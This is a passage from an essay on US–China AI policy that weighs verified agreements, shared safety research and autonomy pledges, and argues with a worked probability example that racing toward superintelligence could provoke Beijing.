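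Verified agreements could reduce the risk from both countries' AI, and Beijing seems at least somewhat interested. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for that danger, and Trump said after meeting Xi in November that the two would work on "joint guardrails". But compliance is hard to check. Inspectors might count chips, but the triple-risk paper predicts that better methods will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware.

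The authors think shared safety research is more achievable, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, America gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing could backfire if the research also made Chinese AI more capable, so governments would need to choose carefully what to share.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it is critical to have an agreement to respect the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such an agreement would address the fear behind the export claim. China broke its promise to leave Hong Kong's system alone, so other countries would need some way to enforce the agreement. It would have to be in place before either side had a decisive lead, because afterwards nobody could punish the side that was ahead for breaking it. America would also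 have to give up on using AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, as Amodei has suggested.

RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, as Clark summarises it, is for people who don't know which of these numbers or doctrines to believe. America would spend money now to keep its options open, partly by investing in AI safety. The strategy still aims for an American advantage, but it doesn't assume that the fastest route to superintelligence is the best way to get one.

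### How racing could make the fear come true

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in an arms race may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely. It adds that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI before. The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. The Soviet Union then built its own bomb, with help from spies inside the American project.

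Something similar could happen with AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Chinese leaders who had planned to put AI in factories and hospitals might read that and decide they need a crash programme too. China would then have a better chance of getting a decisive lead, and American companies would have given it more advanced models to copy.

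Racing could also change what China would do with a lead. If its leaders mainly want to stay in power at home, they have little reason to run distant countries. They would have more reason if they had just won a race against a government they believed was trying to overthrow them. They might demand friendly governments elsewhere so that nobody could threaten them again.

China may race whatever America does. Its companies have commercial reasons to pursue AGI, and Beckley and Brands think the Party will always see a powerful democracy as a threat. In that case American restraint would gain little. But if American racing does provoke Beijing, even a modest reaction could cancel the benefit. Suppose racing cuts China's chance of a decisive lead from 40 to 20 percent but makes its leaders more hostile, so that the chance they would use such a lead to impose their system rises from 10 to 20 percent.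 The overall chance of imposition is 4 percent either way. If the chance they would use a lead this way rose to 30 percent instead, racing would increase the overall chance to 6 percent.
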